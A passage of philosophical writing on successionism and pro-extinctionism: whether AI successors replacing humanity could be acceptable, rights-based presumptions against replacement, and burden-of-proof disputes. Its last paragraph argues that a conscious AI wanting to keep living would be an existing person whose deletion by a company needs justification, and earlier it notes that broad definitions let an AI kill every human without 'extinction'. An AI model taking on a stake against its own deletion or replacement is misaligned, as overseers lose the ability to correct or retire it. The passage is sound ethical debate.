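On further-loss views, it would also be bad that nobody existed afterwards, because happiness, art, science and much else would be lost. People who hold these views can be horrified by extinction and still be successionists. Some of them estimate that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people, and compared with that number the eight billion people now alive hardly count. Some also define humanity very broadly. Bostrom has used the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and the philosophers Hilary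 Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. By such definitions, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction.

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans, but most of them reject killing. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is always a harm to be born, accepts extinction by dying out but not by killing. An exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for someone to wipe out humanity with engineered diseases.

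### Deciding without knowing which future is better

Benatar thinks that an empty world would be better than ours, but that nobody may kill to bring it about. Similarly, a juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty but isn't sure enough to convict has to acquit, and her vote doesn't commit her to thinking him innocent.

A citizen might be 60% confident that AI successors would have better lives than ours and still vote against replacing anyone, because people haven't agreed to it and nobody could undo it. She can vote this way without suspending judgment or understating her confidence. If a debunking argument lowered her confidence to 40%, she would vote the same way. So a presumption against replacement based on rights can make many disputes about bias irrelevant to the decision, even when they matter to what people should believe.

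The burden of proof can't settle every decision, partly because people disagree about what the status quo is. Bostrom and Ord note that it can mean either the present level of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. If AI systems make more decisions every year, stopping the trend means interfering with AI companies, which may say that the burden of proof is on those who want to stop them. One reply is that the rights-based presumption protects people, not trends. A driver whose car is rolling towards a crowd can't demand that the crowd justify asking him to brake. But this reply doesn't work if the trend kills nobody and everyone affected has had a fair say.

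The presumption also doesn't tell us whether to create new minds. People now alive will make that decision for minds that don't exist yet. Only an AI that gets built can object, and it may object to the terms on which it has to live. If it is conscious and wants to go on living, it will be one of the existing people, and a company that wants to delete it to make room for a better model will have to justify that too.
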